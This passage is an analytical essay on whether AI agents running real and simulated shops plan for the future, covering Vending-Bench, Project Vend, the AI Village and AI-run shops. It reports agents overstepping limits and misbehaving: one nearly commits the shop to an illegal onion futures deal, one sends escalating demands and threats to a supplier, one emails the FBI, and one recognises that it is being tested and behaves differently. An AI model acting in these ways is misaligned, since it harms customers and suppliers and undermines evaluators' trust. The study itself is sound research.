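# Do long-running AI agents invest in the future? Evidence from Project Vend, Vending-Bench and the AI Village

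## The experiments and how they were run

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop. Software sends the model a description of its situation and a list of tools, such as an email account, a web search or the price settings of a checkout. The model chooses a tool, and the software carries out the choice, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person after each reply, an agent can keep going for thousands of steps. Since 2025 a few organisations have put agents in charge of small businesses and open-ended projects, some real and some simulated, for weeks or months.

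The model does not change while it works, so any information it has about earlier events in the job must be in the text it receives at the current step. The maximum length of that text is the context window, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter on average than an English word. When the history of the job outgrows the window, the oldest part drops out, and the agent can recover it only by reading something it saved earlier. The system prompt contains standing instructions on the agent's role, goals and rules. Everything else that developers put around the model, including tools, note files, reminders and compulsory procedures, is called scaffolding. So when an agent orders stock a week before running out, the foresight may come from the model, a sentence in the system prompt or a reminder that a programmer installed.

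Whether agents invest in the future matters for safety as well as for business. An agent that gives weight to next month has a reason to gather resources now for almost any final aim, since money, stock, information and goodwill serve most purposes and can be kept for later. Safety researchers call this general point instrumental convergence. An agent that responds only to the latest message has no such reason, however much money it makes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) raises a related concern, describing the ability to acquire capital as a necessity in many hypothetical scenarios where AI is dangerous. *Project Vend*, a June 2025 report by the AI developer Anthropic on an office shop run by its model Claude, also raises the concern that more autonomous systems may one day have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

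### Eight setups, mostly from one company

Nearly all the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. It built the simulated vending-machine businesses, did the physical work for Anthropic's office shop, and in 2026 opened a real shop and a real café under AI management. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, the startup has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it also ranks. Its results have had little independent checking. The research group Epoch AI publishes scores for the newer simulation, Vending-Bench 2, but takes them from Andon Labs' own leaderboard. The nonprofit Sage runs the AI Village, the only setup here that doesn't come from Andon Labs.

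| Setup | Operator and model | Length | Source of the goal | What carried over from day to day | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Andon Labs; nine models | 2,000 messages, up to 222 simulated days | Task prompt | Cash, stock, emails, saved notes, the latest 30,000 tokens | Message limit; ten straight days of unpaid fees |
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs; Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | System prompt: make profits | Cash, stock, saved notes | The operators; a balance below $0 |
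| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs; Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Several months | System prompt, plus targets from a "CEO" agent | The same, plus customer records, purchase costs and reminders | The operators |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Labs; more than 60 models | 365 simulated days | System prompt: bank balance after a year | Cash, stock, emails, notes, reminders | Day 365; more than ten straight days of unpaid fees |
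| Vending-Bench Arena | Andon Labs; several models per game | One simulated year | As in Vending-Bench 2, with individual scores | The same, plus dealings with rivals | As in Vending-Bench 2 |
| AI Village | Sage; a changing group of models | A few hours each weekday since April 2025 | The organisers, with a new goal every one to four weeks | Notes, chat, online accounts and documents | A new goal; the organisers |
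| San Francisco shop | Andon Labs; Claude | Open-ended, on a three-year lease | Andon Labs | Cash, stock, staff, the lease | Andon Labs; an empty account |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs; Gemini | Since 18 April 2026, with no announced end | Andon Labs: run the café profitably | Cash, contracts, permits, staff | Andon Labs; an empty account |

### Calendar time, simulated time and the context window

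The lengths in the table are in real time for a real shop but in simulated time for Vending-Bench, where the clock moves only when the agent acts. Each tool use advances the clock by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and one tool skips to the next morning. Backlund and Petersson report that most runs took 5 to 10 real hours, and that the longest-lasting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached day 222. If that run took the usual time, a simulated month went by in about an hour. To wait a day, the agent only has to make one tool call and pay the daily fee.

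Although a run can cover half a year, the standard setting gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each step, roughly 20,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in the test, filled this window after 51 simulated days on average. After that, the earliest events dropped out of the window, and the agent could trace them only through the bank balance, the storeroom, the mailbox and any notes it had written.

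In the real deployments the mismatch goes the other way, because calendar time passes while the agent does nothing. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) describes the café's AI manager as waking in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and going dormant in between, so it is almost certainly inactive when a customer walks in. The AI Village goes quiet every night and every weekend. An agent that "ran for a month" may therefore have been active for anywhere from a few hours to several hundred.

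### The first Vending-Bench

The simulation, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, came before the real shops. They made each task easy so that a failure would suggest the agent had lost track of what it was doing, not that it lacked skill. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. To stock the machine, it has to find out which products are popular, look up wholesalers near its address and email them. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. An order has to name the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and a second agent, standing in for a human worker, moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

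The simulator calculates customer purchases with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises above the reference. Once a day, the simulator multiplies the normal volume by a factor for the price, adjusts it for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, adds some noise, and caps the result at the stock in the machine.

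Parts of this design affect what kind of investment an agent could make. Deliveries take days, so even basic competence requires looking a little way ahead and ordering before stock runs out. But the formula does not depend on how the agent treated earlier customers, so a good reputation could not have raised later sales in this version.

Each model had five runs of at most 2,000 messages. Because the limit was on messages, an agent that often skipped ahead got through more simulated days than one that used many messages on each order. A run stopped early if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its purchase price.

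For comparison, one person played the same game for five hours through a chat interface, with no more information than the models had, and finished with $844.05 after 67 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini $906.86. Four of the nine models, including GPT-4o, finished on average with less than their starting $500. Individual runs could differ greatly from these averages. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed, though it still had most of its money. It then emailed the FBI about the continuing $2 fee, which it described as theft. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended. The human player did not, but one attempt is too few to show how often people would fail.

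### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real-world shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, and the staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. The published part of the system prompt makes the agent the owner of a vending machine and instructs it to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The agent goes bankrupt if its balance falls below $0. The prompt also gives the rough capacity of the machine and the storeroom, with an instruction not to order far beyond it. Unlike the simulations, the published part gives no end date.

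The agent could search the web, change prices, talk to customers over Slack, and email for help with physical work, which Andon Labs charged for by the hour. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the full history of the shop would not have fit in its context window. Although the shop was real, the email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent.

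The business lost money. Employees persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods, and its steepest loss followed a craze for tungsten cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold below cost. It agreed to abolish the discounts when an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers worked at Anthropic, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic noted that these customers were unusual because they tried from the start to make the agent misbehave. The losses are therefore a poor measure of how the model would treat ordinary shoppers, but they do show how little of what the agent decided lasted from one week to the next.

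Anthropic changed most of the shop's setup for the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a shop run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, payment links for collecting money before ordering, and a tool for setting reminders. The inventory system now always displayed what the agent had paid for each item. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive and set targets, such as 100 sales in a week or $15,000 of revenue in a quarter. A third, "Clothius", made branded merchandise. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

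Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to tell which change was responsible, because Anthropic kept altering the setup and did not clearly separate the phases. Anthropic thinks compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most, particularly making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive agent helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thought they had the same blind spots.

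Anthropic also lent the system to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering items including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in other offices, all at AI companies or firms close to the field, so the customers were unusual in most places where these agents traded.

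### Vending-Bench 2 and its leaderboard

Andon Labs used what went wrong with the real machines to write a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or swap the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even honest ones haggle. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has better tools for notes and reminders. A full run now covers a fixed simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

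The score is now only the money in the bank at the end of the year, and the agent is told this in its system prompt. Stock left in the storeroom on the last day counts for nothing, whereas the first Vending-Bench valued it at cost.

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that by mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484.21 and led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table combines those standings with the scores that Andon Labs published in September on its leaderboard and in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

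| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484.21 | 新智元, November |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,514.70 | Andon Labs, September; 新智元, November |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,181.87 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,936.76 | Andon Labs, September |
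| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628.48 | 新智元, November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619.37 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Andon Labs, September |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047.03 | Andon Labs, September |

This is not a complete ranking. Fable 5.2 stood twelfth in November, which leaves room for about five models above it that the table lacks. The order in the middle also means little, because each score is the average of only five or six runs and the runs vary a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, carries a margin of $1,338 either way, and it sits $9 below Fable 5.2. (Andon Labs' leaderboard gives five runs per model, its September post six.)

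Andon Labs attributes the climb in scores to the best models using their tools at a steady rate all year and getting good prices from suppliers, by bargaining or by looking elsewhere. An agent could do both without weighing one period against another, so the climb is not necessarily evidence of growing foresight. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, almost four times the top score. This figure is calculated, unlike the earlier human score, which came from a person playing.

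Fable 5.2's result raises a different problem, because the model recognised the test. It recalled from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base volume. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get the wholesale price, and so paid about 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports Andon Labs' view that this caution explains only part of the poor score. Even so, a model that thinks its suppliers are testing it may well spend and save differently from one that treats them as ordinary suppliers, and a reader cannot tell from a low balance which behaviour produced it.

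### The Arena, and a figure in the wrong place

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine and its own score. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the round of 24 July 2026, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. The agents could also report misconduct to a management address. That address sent the same automatic reply every time and never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

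TechRepublic also mistakenly gives Claude Opus 5's record of $11,182 as the result of a year of "competitive vending machine operation". The figure is from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, where each model works alone. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at about $3,200.

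In four Arena games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These averages are 27%, 12% and 25% below what the same models earned alone. Rivals at the same spot start price wars, so how much an agent gains from patience depends on what the others do. A low balance in the Arena is therefore weaker evidence of short-sightedness than the same balance in a solo run.

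### The AI Village

Sage, the nonprofit behind the website AI Digest, started the AI Village in April 2025. In it, a group of agents from several developers each have a computer and share a chat room, and the public can watch. The agents work for a few hours each weekday toward a goal that the organisers choose and replace every one to four weeks. The first goal was to pick a charity and raise money for it, and the agents collected about $2,000. Later goals have included organising a live event and selling merchandise online.

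The AI Village has no single score, and its agents usually attempt each goal once while influencing one another, so results can't be averaged the way Vending-Bench's can. But the Village offers a test that the simulations lack. When a goal expires in two weeks, an agent has little to gain from work that takes three weeks to bring any benefit, so if it kept building something past the deadline, the instructions would be a poor explanation.

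### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents businesses with leases, employees and walk-in customers. Luna, an agent running on Claude, received $100,000 and a three-year lease to open a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. It chose the goods, advertised jobs, held interviews, hired staff and commissioned a mural. The lease is the longest commitment in any of these experiments, but people gave it to the agent, so it is weak evidence of the agent's own willingness to commit.

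Reports on the shop's finances conflict. In April, Business Today called it "reportedly profitable". In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local journalist's account under a headline describing an empty shop that was losing money fast. The shop could have been profitable in April and losing money by September. A new shop that loses money may be investing or simply failing, and neither report includes the financial records needed to tell which.

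The Stockholm café is better documented. An agent named Mona has run it since 18 April 2026. Republic World reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini, although some early accounts named Claude. Its loose instructions were to try to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details, and ask for new tools when necessary. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, and recruited baristas to make the coffee. By May the café had taken in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, which any café would have had to pay, and the hope was that the business would level out.

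The Stockholm café run by the AI Mona has not yet made a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model costs at least as much as customers spend.

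## What counts as investing in the future

An agent invests in the future when it accepts a loss or passes up a gain now, has grounds to expect a larger benefit later, and acts because of that benefit. When a business like Mona's café loses money, the agent running it is investing only if all three conditions hold.

What the agent gives up is the easiest part to check. It is usually money, but it can also be shelf space, a sale the agent turns down, or effort. The first Vending-Bench limited the number of messages, so even writing a note used up part of the run. A promise doesn't count until the agent acts on it, because the agent gives up nothing by making it.

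An action counts as investing only if the agent could expect the benefit at the time. An agent that orders extra cold drinks because hot weather is forecast has invested, even if it then rains all week. Buying too many drinks by accident doesn't count, even if the agent happens to sell them.

How large the benefit must be depends on how much weight the agent gives to later periods. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, separate two ideas that everyday talk of patience runs together. Temporal preference is the degree to which an agent values outcomes differently depending on when they occur. The time horizon is the future moment at which someone, or some rule, judges the outcomes against the objective. They write the value of a reward r that arrives after a delay t as

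V = λ(t) × r

where λ(t) is the weight the agent gives to that delay. Suppose the agent must also pay a cost c today, and the reward arrives with probability p. Investing then makes sense if λ(t) × p × r is larger than c and the reward arrives before the horizon. If $60 of stock has a 90% chance of bringing in $100 in ten days, for example, it is worth buying as long as λ is above two thirds.

Vending-Bench 2 fixes both quantities in advance for an agent that follows its scoring rule. A dollar earned on day 20 adds as much to the final balance as one earned on day 300, and a dollar that would arrive on day 370 adds nothing. Such an agent can work out by arithmetic that it should buy the $60 of stock on day 300 and refuse it on day 360, without needing any attitude of its own to the future.

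### Checking the reason

The third condition is the hardest to check because nobody can observe a reason directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so growth is her reason. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

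The same test works for a shop. Suppose an agent refunds $5 for a stale bag of crisps. The operator could rerun the situation, changing only that the customer has already committed to buying from the machine all year, whatever happens. If the agent now refuses the refund, keeping the customer was probably its reason. If it still pays, something else was enough, perhaps a rule about refunds or a habit of being agreeable. Several reasons can also work together when each is too weak alone. Ward and colleagues handle this by fixing a set of outcomes at once, but they acknowledge that checking every possible set is infeasible.

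They tried the method on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user help.

In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence named the explosive and so alerted the model to what it was translating. Changing one fact in a prompt can change how the model interprets everything else. A shop agent told that its customer is guaranteed to return might conclude that somebody is testing it, as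 Claude Fable 5.2 did about its suppliers.

Ward and colleagues also assume an agent that adapts near-optimally to changes in its situation, and say it is unclear how well language models fit this description. Neither of Anthropic's reports on its office shop describes a test of this kind. For the shops, the evidence about the agent's reasons is therefore weaker. It consists of whether the agent mentioned the later benefit when it decided, and whether its behavior changed once that benefit was no longer possible.

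### Five forms and what resembles them

A small business can invest by saving money, stocking up, building a reputation, spending on growth or keeping records. Each of these can look similar in the accounts to behavior that isn't investment.

Saving means keeping cash for a later need or opportunity when the agent could usefully spend it today. Unspent cash doesn't count as saving if the agent has stopped working or doesn't realize it has the money. Backlund and Petersson found that in its worst run of the first Vending-Bench, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out. It kept announcing that it would advance to the next day for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

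The scores don't distinguish saving from inactivity either. An agent that only paid the $2 daily fee for 60 days would still have $380, more than four of the nine models averaged at the end of their runs. An agent that is saving keeps trading and at some point has a use for the money.

Stockpiling means buying more than current sales require because the agent expects a shortage, a price rise or a busy period. An agent can also overbuy because it is mistaken about what is already in the storeroom. The two can be hard to tell apart, since even a well-argued order can rest on a wrong count. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed a supplier to order 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, noting that it had 46 left, sold six or seven a day, and sold more at weekends. The order was careful, since it had about a week's stock and deliveries take days. But it ended the run overstocked because it kept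 ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom.

An agent invests in its reputation when it gives something up today, for example by offering a refund or a low price, so that customers or suppliers will treat it better later. Politeness can lead to the same acts, and it may explain Claudius's discounts and free goods. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, and after the second phase it compared the agents' outlook to that of a friend who just wants to be nice. If that is right, any goodwill was a by-product. An agent investing in loyalty would consider which customers were likely to return and how much they would spend, whereas a merely agreeable agent would give the most to whoever asked most insistently.

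*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a paper on simulated labour markets, gives a clear example of spending on growth. Its agents can either bid for work or train, which earns nothing at first but makes them better at later jobs. An agent that looks only one period ahead bids too often and trains too little. Growth in a real shop is harder to credit to the agent. Anthropic says Project Vend's New York and London machines came about because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, so the company made that investment, if it counts as one.

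Keeping records takes the agent some effort now so that it can act on better information later. It counts as investing only if a later decision draws on the notes, or at least the agent wrote them with a use in mind, since an agent can also fill a notebook out of habit and never open it.

Limits set by the operator can make an agent appear to be investing in several of these ways at once. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent's modest orders may have had less to do with caution than with the system prompt, which set a rough limit of 30 of each product for the storeroom. In the second phase, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent had to check with a person before buying anything. A Hebrew-language article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, describes an early period when people had to approve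 orders for the Wall Street Journal's machine. Later the agent could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own. Someone reading only the financial records might mistake the small purchases for thrift. The agent's requests are better evidence than its spending, because they show what it would have bought without the limit.

### A six-pack and a load of onions

Two episodes from Project Vend both involve the future, and neither meets all three conditions.

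In the first phase, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request "in mind for future inventory decisions". Anthropic lists this among the lucrative opportunities Claudius ignored.

Claudius passed up a gain of roughly $85, less shipping and labour, but turning the customer away made no later sale more likely or more profitable. Its reply only mentions the future, and a courteous shop assistant would write the same thing to end a conversation. An order, a message to a supplier or a note that Claudius later acted on would have been some evidence of planning, but Anthropic reports none of these. Taking the offer would have been a small investment, with about $15 spent now and $100 received once the cans arrived. The benefit Claudius missed was probably only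 days away, so there is no need to ask how it weighed distant ones.

In the second phase, a product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all, using the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The engineer would buy the onions in January. The shop would then pay the engineer the difference if the price had risen above $0.65, and the engineer would pay the shop if it had fallen below that.

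Under those terms the shop would be betting that the price of onions would not rise, without ever owning any. At $0.80 a pound in January it would owe the engineer $60, and at $0.50 it would collect $60. If the price doubled to $1.30 it would owe $260, and its possible loss had no limit. The most it could win was also $260, and only if onions became free. The $0.65 was a guess at the current price, with no forecast for January, and a customer who wants to fix a price may well expect it to go up. The shop charged no fee for taking this risk and had no margin on the contract, although in another message Cash had banned any pricing below a 50% margin.

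The agents were ready to go ahead and only needed exact quotes. They stopped when another employee pointed out the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that, according to Anthropic, bans contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for overreaching. The apology was about the law and did not mention the price risk.

The onion deal is more than talk, because the agents were about to commit the shop to a payment months away. It could also be read as an investment, since Cash had some later use in mind when it wrote that the arrangement could work for other bulk sourcing. But Cash didn't estimate in its message what the shop would gain, or what it would lose if onions became expensive. Its enthusiastic reply fits an agent pleased by an inventive request better than one that had compared January with today.

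### Three explanations for the same act

An act can meet the definition without showing why the agent did it. The agent may have a lasting goal, meaning a concern for later periods that it would act on even if no instruction mentioned them. It may be working to an assigned horizon, a time limit or end date set by its instructions or the scoring rule. Or it may be reacting to its context, in which case the messages and figures there prompt the act and the agent never weighs one period against another.

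Some language models can follow an assigned time horizon, at least in simple tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put 960 investment questions to 30 models. Each offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small open model at the centre of their study, still picked the larger sum about half the time. Only leading commercial models, among them the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose consistently with the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. These were single questions that stated the deadline, whereas a shop agent has to apply its deadline to hundreds of small decisions, mostly without a reminder.

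The evidence that agents react to context is striking, but it comes from an artificial setting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have a treat now or a better one if they waited. The agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decided at each simulated minute whether to wait or eat. Eating earned one point and ended the game, while lasting to the end earned two. Across 19,200 attempts, about 76% of the agents waited to the end.

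Whether the agents waited depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times higher for agents told they were children than for agents told they were adults. When the researchers removed the descriptions of age and appetite, nearly every agent waited. Requiring the agents to question themselves before answering raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help them wait.

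An agent told to be a child who craves sweets may eat the marshmallow because it is playing the part well, so its choice is weak evidence about the model's own patience, though good evidence that a few words of context can make the same model look patient or impatient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports a milder version of this effect, in which DeepSeek-reasoner leaned toward immediate rewards in a "Crisis" scenario with scarce resources and toward delayed ones when the prompt called for a long-term projection. A sensible person might do the same, which makes it harder to judge the model's own patience from these choices.

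The explanations come apart when something about the situation changes. The table gives what each one predicts.

| Change | Lasting goal | Assigned horizon | Reaction to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end date moves closer | The agent keeps making investments that pay off after the new date, if it expects the business or its resources to survive | The agent drops investments that cannot pay off in time and sells down its stock | Little changes unless the new date is in view; any shift follows the wording of the message |
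| Recurring costs vanish | Investment continues, with more cash to fund it | Investment continues up to the end date | Activity may fall, because the shrinking balance that prompted it has gone |
| Someone erases the notes | The agent loses details, then rebuilds its records and returns to similar plans | Much the same, as long as the instructions still give the date | Plans that existed only in the notes disappear |
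| The task changes | The agent tries to keep money, contacts or unfinished projects from the old task | The agent abandons the old projects and plans for the new deadline | The agent follows the new messages and returns to the old task only if something mentions it |

Erasing an agent's notes does little to show whether it has a lasting goal or is just planning for the period it was assigned, because the software resends the system prompt at every step. Moving the end date or changing the task is a much more informative test.

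Backlund and Petersson did remove the recurring cost, though for a different purpose, when they ran GPT-4o mini five times without the daily fee. It sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day. An agent planning for later periods should have sold at least as much, since it had more money for stock, so the result suggests a reaction to context. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4o mini was a small model from before 2025, its runs varied widely, and an agent that is simply bad at the job would also wait.

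Most of what the shop experiments recorded is a single run of events in which nobody deliberately changed anything, and different explanations of the agent's behavior usually predict the same actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Red Bull order is typical. An agent with a lasting concern for its business would restock before running out. So would an agent working to the limit of 2,000 messages, since it placed the order at message 1,460 and had time left to sell the cans. An agent with no view of the future might also write the same email, because its context included the figure of 46 remaining units and emails about low stock usually go on to place an order. Good shopkeeping on an ordinary day in the middle of a long job therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The same agent may also order stock with a deadline in mind but give refunds on impulse, so an explanation of one kind of decision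 may not apply to another.

A longer assignment makes the problem worse. An agent that plans only to the end of a three-year lease will behave for most of those years like one that plans for the shop to last forever. The differences show up around the end of the assigned period, such as in the last weeks of the year in Vending-Bench 2 or on the day the AI Village gets a new goal.

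## Saving cash and stockpiling goods

Net worth, the score in the first Vending-Bench, combines money and goods, so it doesn't show whether an agent saved cash or stockpiled. But Backlund and Petersson also recorded each run's cash, and even the best models did poorly on that measure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which had the highest average scores, each made five runs. Seven of those ten runs ended with a net worth above the starting $500, but only one, by Sonnet, ended with more than $500 in cash. In the other six, the whole gain was in unsold goods or money that the agent had not collected from the machine. The human player held about as much cash as Sonnet did on average, although Sonnet's average net worth was $1,374 higher.

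In Sonnet's most successful run, the agent prioritized filling the storeroom over keeping cash, and its stock grew during the simulation. Backlund and Petersson read this as some mismanagement, since the agent was overlooking goods it already had in storage. This suggests that the agent may not have been deliberately stocking up for a shortage.

Unsold goods counted toward net worth at their purchase price, so buying a can for $1.95 moved $1.95 from the bank to the storeroom and left net worth unchanged until a customer bought the can. The surplus therefore earned the agent nothing, and it may have lost it some sales. In the Red Bull email described earlier, which comes from the same run, the agent gave "current financial constraints" as the reason for changing the order. If it had spent less on surplus stock, it might not have been short of cash.

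In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku built up a stockpile by mistake. It paid a wholesaler, checked its inventory once before the delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. The products then arrived, and Haiku could have sold them. Instead, it emailed the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, the last of them one second. It demanded, among other things, $272.50 for the missing products and $154 for 77 days of fees.

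Unspent cash can also be misleading, because an agent may have stopped trading rather than chosen to save. Gemini 1.5 Flash's bank balance stayed fairly stable mostly for this reason, as four of its five runs failed within a few days without selling anything. In its longest run, o3-mini went through stretches in which it only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Backlund and Petersson report no sign that it was holding the money for a later purchase.

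### Changing the starting balance and the daily fee

If agents manage money with the future in mind, how much they have and how fast they lose it should affect what they do. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance and the fee, running the small model GPT-4o mini five times at each setting. They compared units sold because the starting balance and fee affect net worth whatever the agent does. The table also shows how long an agent could pay the fee without buying or selling anything.

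| Starting balance | Daily fee | Days an idle agent could pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2 | 250 | The standard setting, with 473 units sold on average |
| $100 | $2 | 50 | Far fewer units sold |
| $2,500 | $2 | 1,250 | Slightly more units sold, with too much variation between runs to be sure |
| $500 | $0 | No limit | No increase in sales |
| $500 | $5 | 100 | Every run ended before day 100 |

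The agent with $100 had little room for error. Suppose it had found a product that sold as well as Sonnet's Red Bull, six or seven cans a day, at $3 each. Fifty cans at $1.95 would have cost $97.50 and left $2.50, enough for one day's fee. The agent could have survived this, because a run ended only after ten straight days of unpaid fees, and the cans would have brought in about $20 a day once they arrived. But if it had picked a product that nobody wanted, it would have had no money for a second try. An agent with $500 could afford several such mistakes, which was the main benefit of a cash reserve in the first Vending-Bench.

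The result for $2,500 is limited evidence about how well a model plans, because even an excellent planner would have gained only a little from the extra money. The machine has twelve slots and customers buy only so much in a day, so once it is full of products that sell, there is little use for another $2,000.

The agent's idle waiting without a fee, described earlier, is consistent with the idea that it reacts to a shrinking balance, but the other settings give this explanation little support. GPT-4o mini also stalled with the $2 fee, making its last sale on day 71 on average, about three quarters of the way through the run. The $5 fee put it under more pressure, but every run ended sooner than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

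Even without a fee, waiting used up messages, because every skip to the next morning required at least one of the run's 2,000. An agent that took the limit into account would have kept the machine full while it waited.

### One order under two scoring rules

Sonnet's Red Bull order can also show what a far-sighted agent should have done with its money, which depends on how many days are left and what the score counts. The agent had 46 cans, sold about 6.5 a day, and wanted 60 more at $1.95 each, or $117 in all. The published excerpt doesn't give the selling price, so this example uses $3. It also assumes that sales stay steady, the agent sells the old cans first, and the new ones arrive before the old ones run out in about a week.

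Let T be the number of days left. Customers will buy about 6.5 × T cans in that time, and the first 46 come from existing stock. The number of new cans sold, n, is whatever demand remains after that, up to the 60 in the order. The effect of the order on each score is then

change in final balance = 3 × n − 117

change in net worth = 1.05 × n

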